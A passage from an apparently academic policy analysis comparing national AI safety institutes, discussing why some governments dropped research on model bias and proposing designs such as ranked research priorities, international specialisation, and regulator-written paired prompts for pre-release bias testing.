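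These patterns can't show what caused what. Five yes-or-no factors alone (a statute, early access, generous funding, a single responsible minister, and a population whose languages models handle badly) can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and there are only nine cases. The cases also aren't independent, because the UK's design shaped the American and Japanese institutes. Rost similarly warns that a comparison of six governance arrangements can reveal patterns but can't separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions.

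Changes within one country are somewhat more informative. The UK and US institutes had no statute and depended on voluntary access both before and after their governments dropped bias. Those conditions made the change easy but can't explain its timing. New governments and, in Britain, rapidly improving models better explain the timing.

### Designs in between

One institute can house separate teams, as the UK institute has done since 2024. Its social scientists and security researchers have both produced substantial work. Separating the teams did not protect research on bias, because one minister could still remove a subject from all of them at once. Japan's new benchmark project assigns bias and agents to different groups within one programme, but it has no results yet.

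A parent agency can instead run two programmes, as NIST did with the US institute and ARIA. ARIA continued after the change of president, but the two programmes barely used each other's work, and neither measured discrimination. Canada's two streams could have the same problems.

Araujo and colleagues suggest that an institute publish its priorities in order, explaining why it has chosen some subjects first and which it intends to study next. Their example is a NIST plan for international standards, not an institute's research programme. The UK institute came close in 2025 when it published its criteria for choosing risks, but it didn't rank the subjects it left out. A full list would take almost no extra work. A minister could still change the order, but Peter Kyle would have had to say whether the institute would study bias later or not at all.

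Countries could also divide the work. Araujo and colleagues propose that institutes specialise according to national strengths, so that they don't all run the same general tests. Bias research suits specialisation well because some bias is hard to see from abroad. *Astra* (2026), a paper on AI risk in India, cites evidence that models reproduce stereotypes about caste and argues that lists of safety risks should include caste and religion. But specialising works only if countries share what they find, and they already share the most sensitive results through alliances that exclude some of the nine.

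A more modest arrangement would build on the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal to involve regulators. Britain's equality regulator could write a few hundred pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's sex, race or age, and the UK institute could run them on each unreleased model alongside its tests for hacking. The regulator would decide what to measure, which answers Kyle's objection to scientists deciding what counts as bias. The developer would learn of a problem in time to correct the model. The tests would take little of the institute's time, although they would not show how an employer later uses the model. No institute in the group appears to have tried this.
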